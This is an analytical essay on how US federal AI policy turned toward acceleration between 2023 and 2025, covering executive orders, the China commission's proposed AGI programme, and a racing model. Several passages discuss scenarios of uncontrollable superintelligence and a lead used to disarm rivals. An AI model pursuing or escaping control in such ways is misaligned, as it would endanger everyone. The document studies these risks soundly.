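# The race with China and the turn of US federal AI policy toward acceleration, 2023–2025

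## How US federal AI policy changed between 2023 and 2025

Between October 2023 and December 2025, the US government reversed its policy on artificial intelligence. An executive order from President Joe Biden had required developers of the most powerful AI systems to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and three days later made "global AI dominance" national policy. Over the rest of the year, his administration published a plan for winning an AI race, moved to speed up permits for data centres and began a campaign against state AI laws.

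Officials repeatedly justified the change by citing the need to beat China. The White House's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, opens with the claim that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". "Race framing" here means presenting AI development as a contest that one country will win, so that speed becomes the test of policy. "Acceleration" means policy intended to make AI systems, or the infrastructure behind them, arrive sooner, by removing rules or adding resources. The two often occur together, but not always. Six days before leaving office, Biden signed an order on data centres, published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). In it he warned of competitors who were already "racing to take the lead", but he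 also attached conditions on clean power, labour standards and security that a policy aimed only at speed would have left out.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* calls for a national programme to reach AGI, but its definition sets a higher bar, covering systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That is close to what is usually called superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

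A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Biden's data centre order accordingly defines frontier training as developing a model that roughly matches or surpasses the current state of the art, in performance or in computing resources. Trump used a narrower category in a June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). That order defines a "covered frontier model" as one that the director of the National Security Agency designates as such, based on classified tests of its hacking ability, so even the most capable general-purpose model could fall outside the category.

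Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Regulators like it because a developer can estimate it in advance, when there is no finished model to test. Biden's order of 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set the provisional reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. At that capacity, a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, though real clusters run below their theoretical maximum and would take longer.

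An export control bars companies from sending certain goods or technology abroad without a government licence. The most important controls for AI cover advanced chips and the machines that make them. These controls work by slowing China down, and someone who sees AI as a race with China can favour them, acceleration at home, or both. The Commission's ten leading recommendations in 2024 included both the AGI programme and stronger enforcement of export controls.

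A timeline is an estimate of when AI with a stated capability will exist. "AGI by 2030" is a timeline, though it means little until the speaker defines AGI. A policy speeds up AI if the capability arrives earlier than it would have without the policy. This is harder to show than rapid progress after the policy began.

### What each kind of document can do

Most of the change came through executive orders, written directives from the president. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service guide, points out that neither the Constitution nor any statute gives presidents a general power to issue them, though everyone accepts that the power exists. An order has the force of law only where the president draws on authority from the Constitution or delegated by Congress in a statute. Congress does not vote on the order itself. White House budget officials normally circulate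 a draft among the agencies, and Justice Department lawyers check that it is legal, but these steps rest on an order that President Kennedy signed in 1962, and a president who skips them faces no penalty.

Much of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI consisted of instructions to officials. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities. The order also required private companies to report on large models. To impose this duty outside the government, the order needed a basis in statute, so Biden invoked the Defense Production Act. Congress wrote that law to let presidents prioritize defence contracts and allocate materials for national defence. Trump had used it in 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants open during the pandemic.

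Courts judge a disputed executive order largely by whether Congress has authorized or opposed the action. The test comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. In a concurring opinion that later courts have followed, Justice Robert Jackson reasoned that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action and at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against Congress's will. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, Jackson saw a "zone of twilight" in which the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory.

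A president can generally revoke a predecessor's executive orders, and Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order as the 59th of 78 items in the Federal Register's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Revoking an order does not by itself undo what agencies have already done under it, so in *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), his order of 23 January 2025, Trump told his advisers to review every action agencies had taken under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of AI dominance, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". That qualifier matters because federal law prescribes procedures for agencies that it does not prescribe for presidents, and a court can set aside an agency's action even where it cannot directly review the president's. Biden's data centre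 order lasted only until 23 July 2025, when Trump replaced it with his own order on permits, according to the notes to the federal code in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

A statute is harder to make than an executive order and much harder to remove. Both houses of Congress must pass it, and the president must sign it unless Congress overrides a veto. It then stands until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. Congress also controls federal spending. A valid federal statute can override conflicting state law (preemption), while a president acting alone has weaker tools against the states.

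Trump's order of 11 December 2025 against state AI laws, in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is a good catalogue of them:

- a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws;
- a Commerce Department list of state laws that it considers onerous, with the loss of some federal broadband money for states on the list;
- proceedings at two federal commissions that might preempt some state rules;
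- a draft bill for Congress.

*Executive Order 14365*, a client note from the law firm Taft, observes that the order overturns no existing or proposed state AI law. The order's threat to funding may also be legally fragile. When Trump, in his first term, tried to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement, a federal appeals court found his power at its lowest ebb, because Congress holds the power to spend and had not authorised him to add such a condition. The December order does include the qualifier "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". A state that sued could also point out that in July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In *Youngstown*, the 1952 case on Truman's seizure of steel mills, the Supreme Court noted that Congress had considered authorising such seizures and had refused.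 The parallel is imperfect, because Congress had by then enacted a different procedure for labour disputes, whereas it had enacted no national rule on state AI laws when Trump signed the order.

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report every year on the security implications of trade with China and to recommend action "where appropriate", according to the page for the Commission's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024). All twelve members approved the 2024 report, which gives its 32 recommendations some political weight. But they are not binding, and those addressed to Congress remain suggestions until Congress takes them up.

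Trump's January 2025 order gave his advisers 180 days to produce an AI action plan, which made it due on 22 July. The administration released "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" a day later. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan sets out the president's priorities but creates no legal duties, so agencies must find the authority and money to carry it out elsewhere. Trump supplied some of that authority the same day by signing three executive orders on data centre permits, exports of American AI, and what he calls "woke AI" in government.

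### The sequence of events

| Date | Event | Content | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 order) | Safety reporting and testing | Bound agencies, and some companies through a statute; revoked |
| 19 November 2024 | The Commission's annual report | Call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI | None; advice to Congress |
| 14 January 2025 | Executive Order 14141 (Biden's infrastructure order) | Federal sites for AI data centres, with conditions | Bound agencies; revoked 23 July 2025 |
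| 20 January 2025 | Executive Order 14148 | Revocation of the 2023 order, among many others | Immediate |
| 21 January 2025 | Stargate | Data centre venture that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced at the White House | None; a private investment |
| 23 January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 (the January 2025 order) | "Global AI dominance" as policy; request for a plan | Binds agencies |
| 1 July 2025 | Senate vote on state AI laws | Removal of a moratorium from a budget bill | Left state laws in force |
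| 23 July 2025 | The Action Plan | Recommendations in three pillars | None of its own |
| 24 November 2025 | Executive Order 14363 (Genesis Mission) | AI platform for science, using federal data | Binds agencies |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits and funding conditions against state AI laws | Binds agencies; overturns no state law |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Government access to advanced models before release | Binds agencies; voluntary for developers |

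Seven of the eleven entries are executive orders and none is a statute, so a future president could reverse much of the legal change about as quickly as Trump reversed Biden's policy. Revoking the orders would not remove the data centres that companies build in the meantime.

The order of events does not settle whether the race framing drove this shift or justified what officials already wanted. The Commission called for a race to AGI two months before Trump revoked the 2023 order, which is consistent with the framing having shaped the policy. Yet the reasons Trump gave in the revocation order concern diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, and mention neither AI nor China. By late 2025 the administration was using the language of racing itself. In the Trump administration's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the president placed America in "a race for global technology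 dominance", and the White House compared the project with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, according to *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* (Hendrix, 2025). These later statements do not show that the framing caused the shift, because officials could have adopted it after the decision.

The policy shift may make advanced AI arrive sooner, or it may mainly change who bears its harms or pays for them. How much sooner AI arrives depends on how much the earlier rules delayed development or made it more expensive. Ending a reporting duty might save a developer a few weeks or almost nothing, but either way the government has less warning if a model turns out to be dangerous. Electricity raises the same issue. Biden's infrastructure order stated that AI companies must pay for the power plants and other infrastructure that their data centres need. If households pay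 instead, the data centre may open no sooner, and the company's costs have simply passed to them.

The order of June 2026 falls outside the period but bears on both questions. Trump signed it after abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Under the order, developers may give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order keeps the goal of "global AI dominance," and its access arrangement cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing. A little over sixteen months after revoking the 2023 order, Trump had created a new way for officials to examine the most capable models early if the developers agreed.

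## The argument from racing China, premise by premise

Officials usually argue for "global AI dominance" in a sentence or two, saying that China is racing, so America must go faster. This argument relies on several unstated claims about what China wants, how long a technological lead lasts and whether rushing makes anyone safer. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

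### What counts as race framing

The race framing treats countries as competitors and judges policy by how fast it lets them move. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) quotes a clear example in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

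Commercial competition is different because the contestants are companies, and the runner-up can still make a lot of money. The historian Niall Ferguson, writing for the Hoover Institution (2026), counts two AI races, one among around five companies and the other between the two superpowers. If Google overtakes OpenAI, OpenAI's investors suffer, but American security barely changes. When a company warns that any rule that slows it down will help Beijing, it treats the two races as one.

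In a military arms race, two states build up weapons in response to each other, and they can go on for decades without either winning. An article in Lawfare objects to the race metaphor because a race has a finish line, whereas military AI is an accumulation of dangerous capabilities with no fixed endpoint. Superintelligence is the only plausible finish line, which is why the strongest versions of the argument rely on it. Without superintelligence, the goal becomes vague. According to *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, none of the governments or companies competing for supremacy has a clear vision of what "winning" looks like.

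Someone can also worry about Chinese AI as an ordinary national security problem. That person might want tighter security at AI companies, or more testing of models that could help an attacker, and both would probably slow American developers a little. Race framing can also include very little about China. The security analysts Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, regard China as an adversary that would cheat on any AI treaty. They complain that Trump's Action Plan mentions China only twice, even though its title refers to a race.

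### The four premises at full strength

Abiri, who teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the claim that nations must abandon safety oversight to win the AI race. Its supporters are betting that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring in the near term. They would win first and deal with the dangers afterwards. Abiri argues that the bet makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules cause enough drag for their removal to matter, and if arriving first brings more security than a rushed arrival destroys. All of this takes a rival for granted, so the complete argument also needs a premise about China:

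1. China is trying to reach AGI or superintelligence first.
2. Whoever gets there first gains a durable lead, meaning one that lasts long enough to turn into security or power.
3. Being first brings more security than the haste costs.
4. Rules cost enough speed to matter.

If all four premises hold, the United States should remove rules that slow AI development. The case for adding power plants or chips doesn't depend on the premise about rules, but it does depend on the other three. The case for export controls depends only on the premise that a Chinese lead would be dangerous.

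The case for taking Chinese ambitions seriously can rest on what China might do later, even if it is not racing yet. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, conceded in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series Situational Awareness, that Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American labs. But he expected "extraordinary efforts" from the Chinese Communist Party once it "wakes up to AGI". He thought China could then outbuild the United States, having added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as America has in total. It also seemed able to make 7-nanometre chips, the generation that Nvidia used for its A100, and Huawei's version was perhaps two to three times worse for the money. He thought security at American labs was too weak to stop China from stealing their algorithms, or even a finished model. He concluded that America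 should plan for an all-out Chinese effort.

The argument for a durable lead depends on AI that can do AI research. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, reconstruct it from its proponents' own writings and call it the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI systems eventually take over most of the work of improving AI, and better systems then build still better ones, ever faster. A country that crosses this threshold slightly ahead pulls further away each month, and nobody can catch up. It also uses its systems to develop weapons, such as missile defences, drone swarms and cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, until it can easily disarm its opponents. This position is usually called a "decisive strategic advantage", a term from *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defined it as an advantage large enough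 for complete world domination, according to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*.

Aschenbrenner's example was the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. If superintelligence packed a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would give the same advantage. In a sufficiently rapid "intelligence explosion", a lead of months might be enough. Abiri mentions less dramatic reasons why a lead could last: the huge cost of data centres, export controls on chips, and the difficulty of switching from an AI system built into software that customers already use.

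Aschenbrenner also argued for racing on safety grounds. He expected that developers might need to slow down at the most dangerous moment, perhaps for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, to make sure they could control their systems. The United States could "cash in" part of a two-year lead for this purpose, but a two-month lead would be too short. He did not trust a treaty to secure that time in a tight race, because either side could abandon it and win before the other responded. He thought that once America was clearly winning, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere, in return for safety norms and limits on proliferation. If China won, he feared a dictatorship with automated police and soldiers that no coup or revolt could ever end.

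Dodge and Hochberg reach a similar conclusion without relying on superintelligence. They argue that American law would make American companies obey a treaty on AI, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet conduct under Cold War arms control. Because China is behind in both models and hardware, it gains from slowing everyone else down. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to move "as quickly as possible" and to deny its adversaries the technology.

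The most concrete complaint about rules concerns electricity. Aschenbrenner wrote that American power projects get stuck in environmental review and permitting for a decade, while China goes ahead and builds them. OpenAI made a broader complaint in a 2025 submission to the government, warning that state AI laws could hurt competitiveness and undermine national security. Even a short delay is serious if a lead of months decides everything, so this premise depends largely on the one about durable leads. Abiri rejects this premise, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment.

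### Is China racing to AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, called the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a paper dated May 2025. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote the passage in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

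Later in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, set out the evidence in The Wire China. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and the country's leaders had not made it a national target. The government was mainly trying to get businesses to use AI through its AI+ Initiative, hoping to move the economy away from low-cost exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a large state project to build AGI. They also pointed to China's work on an AI law and its plan for international cooperation on AI governance.

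Rendall and colleagues came to much the same view in October 2026. They thought China was not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wanted to beat America to superintelligence, and they did not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They noted that Washington did not always act as if it were racing either, since it had agreed to let Nvidia's H200 chips go to China under certain conditions, which would be strange in a race for national survival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against Racing to AGI*, had also denied that a race to AGI was under way, but this is hardly independent support, since both also co-wrote the 2026 paper with Rendall.

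Chinese officials do talk about rivalry, and Abiri has collected some of the stronger examples. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". In April 2025 he urged officials to master high-end chips and basic software. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony. In the *People's Daily* in 2025, the computer scientist Gao Wen called AI the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers".

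These remarks are hard to reconcile with the idea that Americans invented the whole rivalry. But they concern chips, software and national standing, and none of them makes AGI the goal. The title of the official report on Xi's April 2025 remarks even calls for AI to be "strongly oriented toward applications". Chinese regulation also looks mixed. In July 2023 the government dropped a plan to require licences for all generative AI services, apparently to help the industry. But it kept security assessments, algorithm filings and strict content rules, evidently because it was unwilling to give up political control for speed.

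Chinese companies are a better reason for doubt. Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba among the established firms that explicitly aim for superintelligence, and cite a Bloomberg report that its chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective. The American push for AGI also comes from companies, so it would be odd to dismiss the Chinese one for being private. Beijing could also take over a successful project later. According to figures Abiri cites, however, China has far fewer resources for AI. It attracted $9.3 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $109 billion in the United States, and had about a tenth of the American computing capacity for AI.

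China could also have a secret programme. Abiri points out that outsiders have to infer Beijing's intentions from public statements and successive drafts of rules, because its internal debates are closed. The absence of a visible race effort is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than it would be for Washington. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese AI progress. A government that wrongly believed it was in an arms race might take risks that it would otherwise refuse.

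There is good evidence that China wants to lead in AI, but little that its government is racing to AGI. This counts against politicians who say the race is already on, but it does not refute Aschenbrenner, who predicted only that China would join in once it understood the stakes. However, an American policy of racing, justified by that prediction, could make it come true. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative takes hold.

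### How long a lead lasts

The best-known figures on the gap between American and Chinese models come from Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, which Abiri uses as his main evidence that leads do not last. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, the top American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and 1.7% in February 2025. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the gap also fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems.

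These figures are now out of date. Some of the narrowing on MMLU may also reflect an easy test, since a test can no longer separate the best models from both countries when they approach full marks. The Arena percentages do not have that problem, but they cannot be converted into months, and the argument is about a lead measured in months.

More recent evidence puts the gap in months. Johannes Späth's *The Great AI Game* (2026), an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, describes a "rubber-band" pattern in which open models, which anyone can download and run, keep closing the gap to the frontier within months. This pattern is a reasonable guide to China's position, because Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI had set the global standard for open models by 2025. Späth nonetheless calls the contest "first-past-the-post"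 for the United States and China, and he thinks the pattern could end if the leading companies stop others from copying their models cheaply.

Abiri gives several reasons why followers catch up so fast. Matching old achievements quickly becomes cheap. Training a model to the level of GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 in 2022. The price of running a model of a given quality fell even faster, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) in the two years to October 2024. Developers openly released about two-thirds of the large general-purpose models that came out in 2023. People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. The Lawfare article goes further, arguing that racing ahead often speeds up competitors because it gives them more to copy.

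All of this describes a follower catching up with a leader who still relies mostly on human researchers. The dominance doctrine is about a later period, when AI does the research, so a narrowing gap in 2024 cannot show what will happen then. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, finds it plausible that AI development will reach a phase in which the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. That phase may not be far off. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages of a feedback loop in AI research were arguably already visible, given how much AI engineering depended on AI coding agents.

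If so, timing matters a great deal. Suppose that removing a rule in 2025 gained American companies three months. That gain would help only if it lasted until the feedback loop took off, and rivals who can copy a new model within months might have erased it by then. Aschenbrenner thought that without much better security, China would wipe out the American lead by stealing the key algorithms or the trained model itself. Tighter security at the labs may therefore do more than lighter rules to make a lead last, though it would probably slow research somewhat.

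The military value of a durable lead in AI is also uncertain. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers well enough to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that an opponent could defeat such methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. No experiment can settle this in advance. The possibility of such an attack is serious enough to worry about, but too uncertain to support a confident claim that a lead of months would bring permanent dominance.

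### Whether haste buys security

Rendall and colleagues describe a "triple risk" in racing. First, America has no guarantee of winning. Second, the race may start a war, since a government that expects a rival to gain permanent superiority has a reason to strike before that happens. Third, a country may build a system that nobody can control, in which case it hardly matters who built it. Racing makes this last danger worse by taking time and money away from alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

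On the risk of war, they acknowledge that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and that it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear power's data centres over what looks like harmless research. But they think a visible intelligence explosion could change that, and that a race would raise tensions over Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

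Rendall and colleagues are more critical of Aschenbrenner's plan for a safe lead. They read it as assuming that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and would then accept American terms or lose a war that did bearable damage. It also assumes that an American government with such a lead would use it for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. An American monopoly could also help a dictator at home. These are good objections to the plan as a whole, but they don't refute its central idea that a country with a longer lead can be more cautious.

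That idea fits a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. In a two-country version with illustrative numbers, each side has a capability score and gains one point for every percentage point of disaster risk it accepts. The side with the higher total wins the race, and a disaster ruins both countries. Each side values its own safe win at 100, its rival's safe win at 20 and a disaster at 0. The United States starts 20 points ahead, and both sides know all of this.

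If neither side cuts safety, America wins, and the outcome is worth 100 to America and 20 to China. But if China accepts a risk just above 20%, it overtakes America and has almost an 80% chance of an outcome worth 100. That is worth about 80 to China, four times what it gets if it doesn't cut safety.

America can see this coming, so it cuts safety too, accepting a risk of *r* percent. To win, China must now run a risk slightly above *r* + 20 percent, which makes racing worth about 80 − *r* to China. Letting America win is worth 20 × (1 − *r*/100), or 20 − 0.2*r*. Racing is worth more to China until *r* reaches 75, so America has to run a 75% risk of disaster to keep China from overtaking. America still wins, but the expected value falls from 100 to 25 for America and from 20 to 5 for China. Both would have been far better off if neither had cut safety, but neither could safely have held back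 alone.

In general, the leader's chance of avoiding disaster equals its lead divided by the "enmity" between the two sides, which is how much more each side values its own safe win than the rival's (here 100 − 20 = 80). If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

| American lead | Value of the rival's safe win | Risk the leader runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 75% |
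| 5 | 20 | 94% |
| 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 80 | 20 | 0% |
| 20 | 0 | 80% |
| 20 | 60 | 50% |
| 20 | 80 | 0% |

The first four rows illustrate Aschenbrenner's point about two years and two months, since a longer lead allows more safety. Better chips, more electricity or tighter export controls would widen the gap in capability without reducing safety, whereas skipping precautions, as the leader does in the model when its lead is short, would make AI development less safe. Race framing makes this difference easy to miss, because anything that makes America faster counts as a gain.

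The last three rows vary how bad the leader thinks a rival's victory would be. If it seems as bad as a disaster, the leader accepts an 80% risk, but if it seems merely disappointing, the risk falls to zero. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials with the Cold War attitude of "Better dead than Red" might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. The investor Marc Andreessen has written that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" (quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). Anyone who believes that should be willing to gamble a great deal to stop it. Some Chinese victories might be that bad, as Aschenbrenner feared, but politicians who exaggerate the danger make reckless policies look sensible.

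Misjudging the lead is dangerous too. If America were 40 points ahead but believed it was only 5 ahead, it would run a 94% risk when 50% would have been enough. But Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the danger rises when teams know more about each other. One reason is that a team that knows it is only slightly behind also knows that a small cut in safety will put it in front.

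The same numbers show why Dodge and Hochberg distrust treaties. If both countries promised full safety, China could raise its expected payoff from 20 to about 80 by secretly breaking its promise. An agreement would therefore need inspections that could catch cheating in time, and Dodge and Hochberg think effective verification is impossible. If they are right, their call to deny China the technology makes sense in the model, because denial widens the lead. But their advice to go as quickly as possible is safe only if the speed doesn't come from skipping precautions.

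Other researchers doubt that a country would gain by cheating. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that in a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use that game in the title of their report for the research organisation RAND, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it can trust the other to do so. A later RAND paper by Philip Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds shared catastrophic risks to its games and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. In the two-country example, if a safe American win were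 worth 85 to China, it would have no reason to cheat, because overtaking would bring it only about 80. Much therefore depends on how well each government expects to fare if the other wins, and governments can change that expectation by what they say and offer.

The model also poses a problem for anyone who hopes to use an American lead to improve safety. The gap between the leader and the runner-up is what matters, and both may well be American. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe the race to AGI as one between US companies, and Armstrong and colleagues found that adding more teams can increase the danger. Suppose one American lab is a year ahead of China but only two weeks ahead of another American lab. Acting alone, it can spend two weeks on caution before it loses first place. It could use the rest of the year only if the leading American companies slowed down together, which would require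 an agreement among them, binding rules or a single government project.

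## The proposal for a Manhattan Project to build AGI

In November 2024, the Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. It wanted contracts with several companies, and did not propose to merge their work or slow any of them down. By contrast, a single government project could let the leading American developers slow down together, because they would no longer be racing each other. Congress never adopted the Commission's idea, but a year later President Trump compared a quite different AI programme to the Manhattan Project when he launched it.

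### The Commission and its influence

Congress set the rules for the Commission (USCC) by statute. The leaders of both parties in the House and Senate each choose three of its twelve members, who serve terms of about two years and have one vote each. The selection criteria include expertise in national security and relations with China, but not in AI. The Commission writes public and classified versions of its annual report, and can address its recommendations to the president as well as Congress.

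For the 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission held six public hearings with 59 expert witnesses and received classified briefings. Its staff do most of the research. Leland Miller, a commissioner, said in an interview for ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that staff commonly object when a commissioner wants to make a claim the evidence doesn't support. The members approved all 32 recommendations as part of the whole report, so their approval is little evidence of how strongly each member felt about any one recommendation. But they also voted on which ten mattered most, according to Cleveland (2024) in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, and the AGI programme headed that list.

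The idea came from Michael Kuiken, who had spent two decades as a congressional aide, including as national security adviser to the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer. He told ChinaTalk that he worked on it with Cliff Sims, a former aide in Trump's White House, and Jacob Helberg, then an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military.

Kuiken sees the Commission's job as looking past "the alligator closest to the boat", meaning the crises that take up a legislator's day. He credits the Commission with the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, a bill aimed at Chinese biotechnology companies. In *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted that Congress and the executive often do not act on the Commission's advice, though it thought the incoming Trump administration might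 take up some of the trade measures.

### What the Commission wanted from Congress

The programme would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, and added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The freelance journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out the same day, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, that these standards are inconsistent, because a system that is only as good as people does not surpass the best of them. The inconsistency would matter in a contract, because the government has to know when the company has delivered.

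One of the Commission's two specific requests to Congress was for broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others", along with the money to pay for them. Congress usually appropriates money a year at a time, so a company that builds a data centre for the government could lose its customer if legislators stop funding the work. A multiyear contract shifts much of that risk to the taxpayer. The Commission did not specify how much money to provide, which agency would be in charge, or who would own the finished system. Kuiken said in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that such details were mostly for the executive branch to settle.

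The other request was for the defence secretary to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. That system is based on the Defense Production Act, which Biden used in 2023 to make companies report on their models. When a government buyer gives an order the ordinary "DO" rating, the supplier must fill it before any unrated order that would delay it. DX orders take priority over both. Companies must accept rated orders, with some exceptions, and must pass the rating on to their own suppliers, so the priority applies throughout the supply chain. The defence secretary and the deputy secretary can grant a DX rating without new legislation, but they have done so for only a small number of programmes, such as nuclear missile submarines and, in 2007, the armoured trucks that protected American troops in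 Iraq from roadside bombs.

The rating would put the programme's orders ahead of other customers' but would not provide money or increase supply. Suppose Nvidia has promised its next 100,000 chips to commercial customers, and the AGI programme then orders 30,000 with a DX rating. If Nvidia cannot make enough for everyone in time, the programme gets its 30,000 first and the other customers, some of which may be American AI companies, wait. The rating would not relieve the main bottleneck, because a factory in Taiwan makes nearly all of these chips and American priority orders do not bind it. The effect could be larger for transformers and gas turbines, where a data centre might be supplied before an electricity utility.

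A DX rating also gives less of an advantage the more widely officials grant it. Orders with the same rating do not outrank each other, so if everything in the "AI ecosystem" had one, AI companies would still have no priority over each other and would also compete on equal terms with submarine builders.

The Commission attached no conditions on safety testing or control. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair by then, thought the Trump administration was not "completely allergic" to regulation, but he was more worried that America would be "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead".

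### The Commission's evidence on China

Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Proof should be in the technology chapter of the Commission's report, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), which compares the two countries at length. The chapter gives ample evidence of Chinese ambition. A state-backed chip fund had just raised $47.5 billion, and officials planned to increase the country's computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025. The chapter also describes a 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and a military that was buying AI for drones and surveillance.

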